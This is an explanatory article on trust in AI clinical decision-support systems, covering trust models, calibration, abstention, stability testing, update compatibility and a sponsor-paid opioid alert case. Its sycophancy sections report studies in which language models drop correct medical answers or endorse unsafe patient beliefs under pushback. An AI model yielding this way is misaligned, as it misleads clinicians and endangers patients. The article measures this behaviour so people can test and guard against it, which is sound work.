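# Trust in AI decision support: integrity, benevolence and systems that abstain when uncertain

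## What it means to trust a machine advisor

A decision-support system is a machine that suggests an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. A hospital may use one to recommend a treatment for sepsis, work out a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin, or estimate the chance that a lung cancer will return. Such a system is an advisor because the doctor can follow, change or ignore its suggestion. The manufacturer is the organisation that builds the advisor and sets its defaults. Much of the research on trust in advisors comes from medicine. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found 27 studies from 2021 to 2024 on how health workers regard these systems.

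Trust matters because users can rarely check an advisor's reasoning in full. A doctor who recalculated every dose by hand would not have to trust the machine, but would also have little reason to use it.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research and predates modern AI. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will perform an action that matters to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

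Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose. The definition also requires another party, whom the person perceives as acting of its own will. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but on this definition does not trust the weather, because the weather has no will. Philosophers dispute whether software can meet that condition, but *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often treat AI systems as if they meet it. Every advisor also has a manufacturer, which does act of its own will.

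Mayer and colleagues then ask what makes one party seem worth trusting, and reduce a long list of earlier proposals to three components:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets a party get results in some specific domain. It does not carry over: an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any motive of profit.
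- **Integrity** means that the party keeps to a set of principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. The last condition matters. A firm that pursues profit at all costs, and never deviates, keeps to a principle, but few of its customers would credit it with integrity.

A person can have some of these components without the others, which the paper illustrates with a mentor at work. Suppose that she has ability and integrity: she knows the profession and the company thoroughly, and she keeps her word. She lacks benevolence towards the junior employee who comes to her for advice, in that she has no particular attachment to him or her. The employee would probably accept her judgement on a technical question, but would hold back from admitting a serious mistake, because she might use the information in whatever way helps the company most, at the employee's expense.

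All three components vary by degree, and people learn about them at different speeds. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, when a newcomer can ask others about someone's record but has not yet experienced how that person will treat them, and that benevolence matters more later. Their proposal concerns people in organisations, but if it also holds for machines, a buyer who relies on references and published tests will know more about an advisor's ability and integrity than about whose interests it serves.

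### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) adapted this work to machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Three kinds of information support this attitude. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. Purpose is why someone built it and whether people are using it within the range its designer intended.

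The table below shows how Lee and See match their categories to the older ones. The last column restates each pair as a question a buyer could ask.

| Component in Mayer and colleagues | Ground of trust in Lee and See | Question about an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often is its advice right on the task at hand? |
| Integrity | Process | Does it reach its advice in a way that suits the case and that the user accepts? |
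| Benevolence | Purpose | For whose goals did the manufacturer build it? |

The two sets of categories match less closely than they appear to in the table, because they sort the same earlier trust factors differently. Mishra, another management scholar, had named reliability as a factor. Mayer and colleagues count poor reliability against integrity, while Lee and See put reliability under performance. Shared values fall under integrity in the older scheme and under purpose in the newer one. *Trust in Automation* itself puts predictability under performance in the text but under process in its summary of earlier studies.

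Process also covers less than integrity. An algorithm that suits the situation and achieves the user's goals is competent, but that description includes no principle such as honesty.

Purpose and benevolence are the loosest match, and the one with the most serious consequences for a buyer. Lee and See connect purpose with a positive orientation towards the user, but their definition concerns use within the designer's intent, which may not be to benefit the user. Suppose a manufacturer designs a prescribing aid to steer doctors towards its own drug. Doctors who use the aid as intended satisfy the letter of the definition, even though its design shows no benevolence towards them or their patients.

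Even so, the newer scheme adds a useful account of how users get from one kind of information to another. A user mostly sees performance, infers something about the process from it, and then infers something about the purpose from the process. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be volatile. Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust based on an understanding of motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. A user who knows only that an advisor has been right so far has little reason to keep trusting it after its first bad error.

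### Predictability as a fourth component

Dietz and Den Hartog (2006), in *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, add predictability, meaning consistent and regular behaviour, to the original three attributes. They hold that it differs from both competence and integrity. They include it partly because these four attributes came up most often in the literature they reviewed. They also argue that the lack of any one of the four may prevent a decision to trust, so a measure of trust should assess each separately. Predictability was marginal in most of the fourteen published questionnaires on workplace trust they examined, which they found odd.

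Mayer and colleagues had given two reasons for caution about predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody brings that boss bad news. Consistency also cannot establish integrity, because a person may be consistently self-serving. Both points are right, but they show only that predictability is not enough on its own, and the mentor example shows the same about ability. A separate measure of predictability could still be useful.

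The case for measuring predictability separately seems stronger for machine advisors than for colleagues. Suppose two advisors are each right on 90 percent of cases. One always gets the same tenth of cases wrong, so an experienced user can learn where to be careful. The other errs unpredictably, giving different advice for the same patient when the case is described in slightly different words or entered again the next morning. Both would get the same score for ability. In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) apply the four-component model to AI and add that predictability reinforces a person's view of the other three components and matters especially for lasting trust.

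An advisor has behavioural stability if it gives the same advice on equivalent cases, across repetitions, wordings, versions and time. This stability bears on integrity because nearly every user would accept the principle of treating like cases alike. Testers can also measure it without settling questions about the machine's intent.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a property of the advisor, a state of mind in the user, or an action, and these three need separate names. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the advisor, and of the people behind it, that would justify trust. Trust is the user's willingness to be vulnerable to the advisor's mistakes because they expect it to serve their goal. Reliance is what the user does with the advice.

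*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, describes how a user comes to trust and rely on an advisor. Nobody observes the advisor's actual trustworthiness directly, so the user judges it from cues such as a certificate, a colleague's opinion or a few weeks of experience. This perceived trustworthiness influences how much the user trusts the advisor. The user then weighs that trust against the stakes and decides whether to rely on the advice.

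The connection can fail at any of these steps. Two users may reach different views of the same system because one relies on a certification label and the other on experience. A user who trusts an advisor a good deal may still do the job alone when the possible harm is serious, while someone under time pressure may accept advice without trusting it much. In a cross-cultural study by Everett and colleagues, so far a preprint, people reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones, yet shifted their own judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

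Researchers disagree about whether trust includes the action it leads to. Dietz and Den Hartog treat belief, decision and action as parts of trust, whereas Mayer and colleagues limit trust to the willingness to be vulnerable and treat the action as its outcome. The narrower definition is safer for evaluating an advisor, because it keeps evaluators from treating questionnaire answers as evidence of behaviour. None of the 14 questionnaires that Dietz and Den Hartog examined measured actual risk-taking. In the medical review by Tun and colleagues, 16 of the 27 studies used qualitative methods, such as interviews, which are good for finding out why clinicians feel as they do. To learn how clinicians use the advice, a hospital has to record their decisions before and after they see it, including in cases where the advice is wrong.

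### Why more trust is not the aim

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. More trust would have helped in the mills but made matters worse on the ship.

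The aim is therefore for trust to match trustworthiness, but an overall match is not quite enough. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, so that it follows the capability of a particular function at a particular moment. A radiologist whose confidence in an advisor is right on average may still rely on it too much for rare conditions and too little for common ones.

Much applied research looks for ways to increase trust. Tun and colleagues acknowledge that trust in an unreliable source can lead to deaths, but they studied what would increase health workers' trust, and their eight themes range from clinical reliability to usability and training. Better reliability makes an advisor more trustworthy, whereas a smoother fit with the clinical workflow may raise trust without improving the advice. Everett and colleagues warn against assuming that more trust is better, and point out that readers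 can easily take findings about what increases trust as instructions for getting a product trusted, whatever its merits.

### Automation bias, calibration and abstention

Automation bias is a well-known form of excessive reliance in which a person follows a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Everett and colleagues cite simulated flight tasks in which people with automated recommendations made more errors of commission (acting on a bad recommendation) and omission (missing a problem because the machine did not flag it) than people without them. Schlicker and colleagues link automation bias to a tendency to overestimate a system at first. They discuss it alongside algorithm aversion, in which people seem to underestimate a system after seeing it fail.

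An advisor could counter both tendencies by showing how likely it is to be right on the case at hand. The information helps only if the stated confidence is accurate, and the name for that is calibration: agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If an advisor attaches a confidence of 80 percent to a hundred suggestions, about eighty of them should turn out correct. Calibration says nothing about skill. An advisor that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent on every case is perfectly calibrated, and its user learns nothing about which cases to worry over. (Lee and See use the same word for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability, which is a different matter.)

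An advisor that abstains goes further than reporting low confidence: it withholds its suggestion on a case and tells the user so. A cautious system abstains whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold, while an always-answering system gives a suggestion on every case, even when that suggestion is little better than a guess.

Anyone who designs, buys or judges an advisor has to decide whether it should always answer or sometimes decline. In an invented example, an advisor that always answers handles 1,000 cases and is wrong on 100. A cautious version of the same advisor declines to answer the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest, which include 60 of the 100 errors. It is wrong on 40 of the remaining 800, so its error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent. But the user now has to decide the 200 hard cases alone, and the withheld suggestion was correct on 140 of them. If the user would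 get more than 140 right unaided, declining does no harm and removes 60 chances to be misled. If the user would get only 100 right, simply following the advisor that always answers would have produced better results on those cases.

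## Checking integrity: does the system behave consistently?

The example of the 1,000 cases relied on the assumption that each advisor would give the same advice if someone entered the same cases again a week later. A dosing formula would, but a large language model might not, because it composes its answer word by word with an element of chance. Such inconsistency counts against an advisor's integrity, although the idea of integrity needs some adapting before it applies to a machine.

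A tester has to judge an advisor's integrity by what it does and what its manufacturer claims for it, since software has no conscience. Part of integrity is honesty about limits. If nobody has tested an advisor on children, the manufacturer should say so in the manual, and the screen should not show a confident dose for a six-year-old. Another part is a process that suits the task, which Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call process integrity. Suppose an advisor detects pneumonia from a mark that the portable X-ray machine leaves on the image, because staff use that machine for the sickest patients. That advisor would lack process integrity even if its scores were good. Behavioural stability is the easiest part for an outsider to test because the test needs no access to the code.

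### What a claim of integrity is worth

The easiest way for a system to show integrity is to claim it. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) tested how such claims affect users. Their 160 participants estimated the calories in 15 plates of food from photographs, choosing from four options for each. Participants guessed first, then saw an AI assistant's guess with an explanation, noted whether they thought the assistant was the better judge of that dish, and chose whose guess to submit. They gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. The assistant was wrong on the same four rounds for everyone.

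Only the explanations differed between the four groups of 40. The baseline text gave the source of the data and the calorie total. The honesty text opened with a statement that honesty is important, then described the assistant's uncertainty. The transparency text described how the assistant reached its answer. The fairness text disclosed possible bias, for instance that the people who labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry were all Western and none was a chef.

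The researchers counted trust as appropriate on a round if the participant correctly judged which guesser was better and chose that guesser. This happened on 41.8 percent of rounds in the baseline group, 43.3 percent with honesty, 41.0 percent with transparency and 55.2 percent with fairness. The honesty group reported about 8 points more trust on a 100-point scale, but its trust was appropriate hardly more often than the baseline group's.

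The fairness result is more encouraging, but smaller than it looks, because the disclosure mostly brought beliefs into line with choices and improved the choices themselves only a little. On some rounds, participants acted against their own belief and still picked the better guesser, or an equally good one. These made up 32.7 percent of rounds in the baseline group and 21.8 percent in the fairness group. Adding the rounds with appropriate trust gives the total share of rounds on which people picked the better guesser or an equally good one, which was 74.5 percent at baseline and 77.0 percent with fairness. The baseline text was also less than half as long as the others, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the content alone. One participant took the admission of bias as a reason to trust the assistant over their own common sense.

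Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately left out consistency because it implies longer use and belongs more to behaviour than to explanations. These same qualities make consistency harder to fake. Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" signals of trustworthiness, which demand something of the maker and so help guard against deception. Publishing results from a stability test demands much more of the maker than writing a sentence about honesty, particularly if the results are bad.

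### Why stability matters, and why it is not enough

Errors are easier to guard against when they are confined to one kind of case. Suppose a pharmacist notices over some months that an advisor gets doses wrong for patients with poor kidney function. Of 1,000 patients, 150 have poor kidney function, and all 100 of the advisor's errors are among them. She checks those 150 doses by hand and catches every error. If the same 100 errors were scattered evenly over all the patients, her experience with the advisor wouldn't help her choose which doses to check, and 150 checks would catch only about 15 errors.

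Stability alone proves little, though. An advisor that always mistook pounds for kilograms would overdose every patient by a factor of 2.2 and still get a perfect score for consistency. A tester therefore needs cases with known answers, and should report accuracy alongside stability. Some changes in advice are also welcome, such as those that follow a new treatment guideline. A change counts against the advisor only if nothing in the case or in medical knowledge justifies it.

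The six tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the slowest.

| Test | Measure | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the same case several times | Share of cases on which every run gives the same advice | The recommended treatment varies from run to run |
| Reword the case | Share of cases on which the advice changes, compared with plain repetition | Wording changes the advice clearly more often than chance does |
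| Change an irrelevant detail | The same share, plus the direction of the changes | The changes mostly go one way |
| Dispute a correct answer | Share of correct answers withdrawn, and share of wrong answers corrected | The advisor gives in about as often when it is right as when it is wrong |
| Compare two versions | Share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right | New errors appear where users had learned to rely on the advice |
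| Follow results over time | Monthly error rate, coverage, and answers to a fixed set of cases | Errors climb, or answers change although nobody announced an update |

### Repetition, wording and irrelevant details

Even a little randomness in an advisor's answers can cause frequent disagreement between runs. If a case has two possible answers and the advisor gives its usual one with probability *p*, two separate runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 0.9, this is 0.82, so two doctors who enter the same patient will get conflicting advice 18 percent of the time. Ten runs would all agree only about 35 percent of the time. Many accuracy tests run each case only once, so they cannot detect this inconsistency.

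Manufacturers can remove most of this variation by turning down the setting that controls randomness. The advisor then repeats itself when it receives exactly the same text, but its advice may still change when the wording does, so rewording needs its own test. The rewording result is only meaningful when compared with the repetition result. If the advice changes on 5 percent of cases when the tester repeats them and on 12 percent when the tester rewords them, wording accounts for roughly 7 percentage points.

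Good variants are hard to write. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), which tests how medical advice holds up under pressure from patients, uses ten versions of each topic with the same safe answer. But the versions also differ in the patient's mistaken belief, so a change in the advice could come from the belief or from the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, the facts must stay identical across versions, and a clinician should confirm that they do.

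In the third test, the tester changes one fact that should not matter, such as the patient's surname, the order of the laboratory results or the job of the person asking. Clinicians need to agree beforehand on which facts should not matter, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a detail was relevant. The direction of the changes in advice matters as well as their frequency. Suppose a change of surname alters the advice in 50 cases out of 1,000. The advisor is noisy if 25 of those patients get stronger treatment and 25 get weaker, but it is biased if 48 of the 50 get weaker treatment.

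### Pushing back on a correct answer

Language models also tend to give in to a user who disagrees, a weakness researchers call sycophancy. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Why LLMs Give In*, using 500 medical questions and five open-weight models, which a hospital could run on its own computers. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user disputed the answer with a false claim. The models withdrew 6.99 percent of their correct answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.41 to 14.12 percent.

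Models gave in to self-described physicians on 9.01 percent of trials and to laypeople on 5.05 percent, although a user's job has no bearing on what is medically true. The least steady model gave in to physicians on 20.81 percent. This is an awkward trait in an advisor for doctors, who need a second opinion most when they have made a mistake, even if some deference to expertise is defensible. Lack of knowledge was not the main cause, because models still gave in on 6.30 percent of trials when Ping and colleagues put the verified answer into their instructions.

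A bare contradiction succeeded on 8.69 percent of trials, while one that cited invented clinical guidelines succeeded on only 5.67 percent. In the written reasoning of two of the models, Ping and colleagues found more scrutiny of a fake source when it arrived after the first answer than when it came with the question. They also found that models gave in about 77 percent of the time when more than 40 percent of the reasoning went over their own earlier answer. These are correlations, and written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Still, a tester should include plain disagreement, since it succeeded more often than the fake guidelines did.

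Joy and Farhan tested longer conversations and found much worse results. They ran 600 five-turn dialogues on 20 models. In each one, a patient states an unsafe belief, defends it on successive turns by citing personal experience, friends and family, and articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. Unsafe agreement rose from 5.9 percent of answers on the first turn to 58.5 percent on the second and 75.7 percent on the fifth. An explicit instruction not to give in lowered the average over all turns from 58.0 to 43.9 percent and delayed the first unsafe agreement by about 0.8 of a turn, but most conversations still included unsafe agreement at some point.

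One model, GPT-OSS-120B, withdrew 0.41 percent of its correct answers in the first study but agreed to something unsafe in 78.3 percent of conversations in the second. Several differences between the studies probably contribute to this gap. Ping and colleagues challenged each answer once, on factual questions. Joy and Farhan applied pressure over four turns, on everyday decisions about care, and counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all, even with caveats. The model also graded every answer in the first study, including its own. Its grades agreed well with those of human raters on a sample, but its top rank in that study is still somewhat suspect.

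A supplier's claim that its advisor "resists pressure" therefore means little without a description of how it was tested. Results also depend on the questions. Ping and colleagues found sycophancy rates of 16.6 percent on questions about risk factors and how common diseases are, against 1.8 to 5.5 percent in the other categories, and sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. They also found that models gave in more often when the challenge came after an answer than when the false claim came with the question. SycEval, a 2025 test that used the same collection of medical questions, had found the reverse. Most of the models in the two 2026 studies are open-weight, and newer products may do better or worse. A buyer has little choice but to test the exact product, using the kind of disagreement the buyer's own staff would voice.

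A system could pass this test by never changing its answers. A good advisor gives way when the user is right, so the tester should also dispute wrong answers, using true corrections, and report how often the system changes its answer in each case. Joy and Farhan cite an older experiment, FlipFlop, in which models changed 46 percent of their answers after simple pushback, such as being asked whether they were sure, and accuracy fell by 17 percent. The number of changed answers alone does not measure how many of the changes did harm.

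### Comparing versions

An advisor that passes all of these tests may still change when the manufacturer updates it. Suppose the old and new versions each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 cases, so both are 90 percent accurate, but they have only 40 errors in common. The new version has fixed 60 old errors and made 60 new ones. It is therefore correct on 840, or 93.3 percent, of the 900 cases that the old version got right.

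The 93.3 percent figure is not far above what chance would give. If the new version's errors had fallen at random, it would still have handled about 90 percent of the earlier successes correctly. The lowest possible figure, with no errors shared between the two versions, is 88.9 percent. A user who had learned the old version's 100 weak spots would now check 60 cases unnecessarily and miss 60 new errors.

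Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, called this property the compatibility of an update with users' earlier experience. They showed that an update can make the AI more accurate but the human-AI team less accurate. Suppose the old version made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the new version makes 80, including 30 that the old one also made. The AI's accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent. But a user who corrects errors only where the old version made them used to let none through and now lets through 50.

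On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to retrain the system with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make. As *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) summarises the result, making an update more compatible generally lowers its accuracy, although Bansal and colleagues report that a designer can often get a more compatible update that is still accurate. How much accuracy to give up seems to depend on the users, because people who have worked with the old version for years have a lot to unlearn, while new users lose nothing from an incompatible update.

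Whatever the manufacturer decides, it should tell users that the advisor has changed and, if possible, on which kinds of case. For Liao and Sundar, appropriate trust includes users adjusting their trust when the system's trustworthiness changes. After a silent update, users can't do this until somebody notices the new errors.

### US rules on planned changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that legally counts as a device. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change to such a device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" and, once it is approved, make the changes in it without applying again. In its December 2024 final guidance on these plans for AI software, the FDA asks for a description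 of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A plan of this kind protects users only as well as its tests do. If the protocol requires only that overall accuracy not fall, the version with 60 new errors would pass. A buyer can ask to see the acceptance criteria and ask that compatibility be one of them. Some advisors fall outside these rules because US law does not treat decision-support software as a device if, broadly, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Buyers of those products may need a contract that gives them notice of updates and the right to test them first.

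### Following results over time

Performance can also drift when nobody has touched the software. For example, a hospital may open a new clinic and its patients become older, or the laboratory may buy an analyser that gives slightly higher readings. A hospital can distinguish such changes from changes in the advisor by running the same set of cases every month. If the advisor's answers change, something in the product has changed. If they hold steady while errors on real patients increase, the cause more likely lies in the patients, the equipment or the way staff enter the data. Ping and colleagues chose models they could run themselves partly because commercial services may change without notice.

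Sample size limits how quickly anyone can detect a rise in a system's error rate. If the true rate is 10 percent, a monthly estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so an estimate of 12 percent is worth investigating. With 100 cases, the standard error is 3 points, and even an estimate of 15 percent could be due to chance. Small hospitals may need to pool their results or wait for several months of data.

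The hospital also needs a way to establish the correct answers independently of the advisor. If doctors follow a wrong suggestion, the patient's record will match the advice and the error will look like a success. Later laboratory results can reveal such errors, and so can a second reading of a random sample of cases by someone who has not seen the advice.

### The abstention rule has to be stable too

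A system that can abstain decides both what to advise and whether to advise at all. The decision to abstain can vary between runs even when the advice does not. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is at least 80 percent, and its confidence on a given case varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If its average confidence on a case is 81 percent, it will decline to answer about 31 percent of the time. A doctor could get an answer on Monday and none on Tuesday for the same patient, with no new information. If the average is 90 percent, the system will almost never decline, because the threshold is five standard deviations away.

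Only cases near the threshold are affected, but there may be many of them. If 100 cases out of 1,000 are spread evenly within 4 points of the threshold on either side, the advisor will answer about 27 of them on one run and decline them on the other. The usual summary figures would not show this, because coverage could be 80 percent on both days but include different patients, so the tester has to compare the runs case by case.

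Averaging the confidence over four runs would halve the noise, if the runs are independent, and cut the 27 cases to about 14. Another option is two thresholds for a patient who is already in the system, so that an advisor that has answered at 80 percent withdraws its answer only if confidence drops below, say, 76. The answer would then appear and disappear much less often for the same patient, but two identical patients could be treated differently because only one of them had an earlier reading that reached 80 percent.

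However the hospital chooses its threshold, it should put abstentions through the same tests as answers. Rewording a case should not turn an answer into a refusal, and a user should not be able to get a suggestion just by insisting when nothing about the patient has changed. Updates need particular care because a new version may report confidence on a slightly different scale. If every confidence figure rose by 3 points, the advisor's suggestions could stay the same, but the old threshold of 80 would now let through all the cases that used to score between 77 and 80.

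## Judging benevolence: whose interests does the system serve?

A decision support system can pass every stability test and still work against the patient, for instance if a drug company pays for an alert that steers doctors towards its product. Buyers therefore have to check separately whose interests the system serves. Mayer and colleagues called concern for the other party's interests benevolence, but they were describing people, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be benevolent.

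### Can a machine mean well?

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that medical AI can be relied on but not trusted. He compares two men. Stan, a thief, has watched a homeowner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and plans a burglary around her routine. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Both men rely on another person, but it seems odd to say that Stan trusts the homeowner.

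Hatherley offers two explanations of the difference, and both rule out trust in machines. The first draws on several influential philosophers, who hold that trusting people involves believing that they care about your interests or bear you goodwill. An AI system has no motives, so it can do neither. The second explanation is that trust creates obligations. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust owes the patient a genuine effort and deserves blame if she doesn't make it. When an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

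Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by breaking trust into components. He accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But he thinks it cannot act from goodwill or commitment, and that it can disappoint people but not betray them. People can still predict that the system will perform, which Ryan calls reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him even though he is not trustworthy.

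Both arguments build goodwill or blame into the meaning of trust. *Trustworthy AI* objects that this conflicts with ordinary speech: people say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. A theory that implies they are all mistaken has to explain why. The objection has limited force, because people also say that a car refuses to start without concluding that it has a will. The choice of word makes little practical difference. A doctor who follows an AI system's dose recommendation runs the same risk, and has the same reason to care what the system's makers wanted it to achieve, whether her attitude is called trust or reliance.

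### Defences of trust in medical AI

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply to Hatherley with an account of trust that does not require the trusted party to have motives. On their view, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control of whatever makes it trustworthy. A pharmacist who recalculates every dose does not trust the AI in this sense, but one who checks one dose in fifty does. One attraction of this account is that a hospital could measure trust by counting the checks.

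Hatherley's example of the thief is a problem for the account of trust as reliance with little monitoring. If Stan, the thief, stops watching the house because the homeowner's pattern has held for a month, he would count as trusting her. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, which is sympathetic to the account, concedes that trust of this kind is a thinner form of reliance. The account also leaves out whose interests the system serves, which is what a buyer most needs to ask. A doctor who stopped checking an advisor that quietly favours its sponsor's drug would count as trusting it.

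In *Intentional machines*, Starke, Brule and colleagues restore intentions to the account of trust in AI. They answer two charges, that trusting AI is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. Against the first, they point to "technically mediated intentions" evident in the system. Similarly, a speed bump has no intentions of its own but embodies a council's intention to slow traffic. The paper then distinguishes reliability, competence and intentions as three aspects of trust.

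This defence is more useful to a buyer because it includes intentions among the things to examine. But the intention behind the speed bump is the council's, and a system that learns from data can also do things nobody intended, like the pneumonia detector that relied on a mark from the portable X-ray machine. An advisor's design is therefore imperfect evidence of what its makers wanted.

In Simion and Kelp's theory, which *Beyond the algorithm* describes, trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Goodwill strengthens it but is not essential. A machine's obligations come from its functions, which are what its designer meant it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. This avoids the puzzle about motives but makes trustworthiness depend heavily on who chose the function. An alert that was designed to sell opioids and has done so for years would seem to fulfil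 both functions. A defender could reply that a medical tool has obligations to patients whatever its designer wanted, but those obligations would have to come from medical ethics or the law rather than the design.

### The people behind the machine

An international panel, reported in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, agreed that trusting health AI means, at minimum, giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. The panel also agreed that trust leaves a person open to betrayal. A common view is that the people who build and deploy the system are the ones who could betray that trust. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users. Ryan can accept this, since he denies only that the technology itself deserves trust, and he worries that the phrase "trustworthy AI" lets companies shift responsibility onto their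 products. Starke and colleagues can accept most of it too, because the intentions they find in a system come from people.

Liao and Sundar use the term "intention benevolence" for the degree of benevolence behind the creation of a technology. It covers the intended use, such as serving users' values, and intended compliance, such as a commitment to privacy. Both are plans, and a manufacturer writes its own statement of intended use, so a buyer has to check these plans against what the company does. They also observe that users may infer a system's intentions from when it does and does not offer help. An abstention can therefore affect what a doctor thinks of the manufacturer.

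Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, argue that benevolence depends on how well the technology and the organisation using it together take account of the interests of those affected. (Mayer is one of the three researchers behind the 1995 definition of trust.) They imagine a bank whose AI favours married mortgage applicants. A married couple who disapprove of such discrimination would rate the system low on integrity but high on benevolence towards them. Singh and Mayer also point out that a lack of prejudice is neutral and falls short of wanting to do someone good.

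Some philosophers doubt that organisations can have goodwill either. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* explains their view that institutions have goals and devices have functions, which both differ from human motives. This matters less to a buyer than it might seem, because a company can make promises, answer questions and pay compensation, which an algorithm cannot do on its own account.

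Benevolence is also hard to judge in practice because several organisations usually shape an advisor, and their interests may differ. A manufacturer might design a discharge advisor around patients' recovery, and a hospital short of beds might then adjust it to recommend earlier discharge. The patient bears the risk, even though the doctor is the one using the advisor. Calling such an advisor "benevolent" means little without saying whose benevolence is meant and towards whom.

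### How a manufacturer's interests enter the advice

A manufacturer's interests can shape a system as early as the choice of target, the quantity the system learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used US system that selected patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. This could happen without anyone wishing them harm. Cost was a convenient target for organisations that pay for care, but patients needed one based on illness.

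Defaults, including the abstention threshold, can influence doctors without any false statement. A busy doctor may accept the drug that is already selected or the first one on a list. An alert's trigger determines how many patients it affects. An alert about pain treatment that appears at a pain score of 4 will affect many more patients than one that appears at 7.

The best-documented case of a sponsor shaping such choices is Practice Fusion, a company that supplied doctors with electronic health records. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion had solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that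 included paying Practice Fusion.

According to the department, Practice Fusion made similar deals with other drug companies. It let sponsors help choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and, in some cases, draft its wording. Some of the alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards. The company told sponsors how much they could expect their sales to grow. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. About $26 million of the total was for criminal fines and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, including a separate allegation that Practice Fusion had misrepresented what its software could do.

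A doctor could not have seen any of this on the screen. An alert might cite a real guideline and still exist only because a sponsor had paid for it and chosen that guideline over another.

Some newer chat assistants face a similar conflict of interest because they depend on advertising, though no comparable scandal has come to light. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, was free to verified US clinicians in 2025 and earned most of its revenue from advertisements. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health. Keeping advertisements separate from answers addresses the crudest risk, but a buyer must still trust the company's claim that they are separate or find a way to test it.

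Manufacturers may also want data. The Royal Free London hospital trust shared identifiable data on 1.6 million patients with Google DeepMind; the stated aim was to improve care for acute kidney injury through an alert app. *Artificial intelligence for good health* reports doubts about whether testing the app required so much data and why DeepMind needed to keep it indefinitely. A hospital that pays little for an advisor should ask whether the manufacturer is also getting patient records in return.

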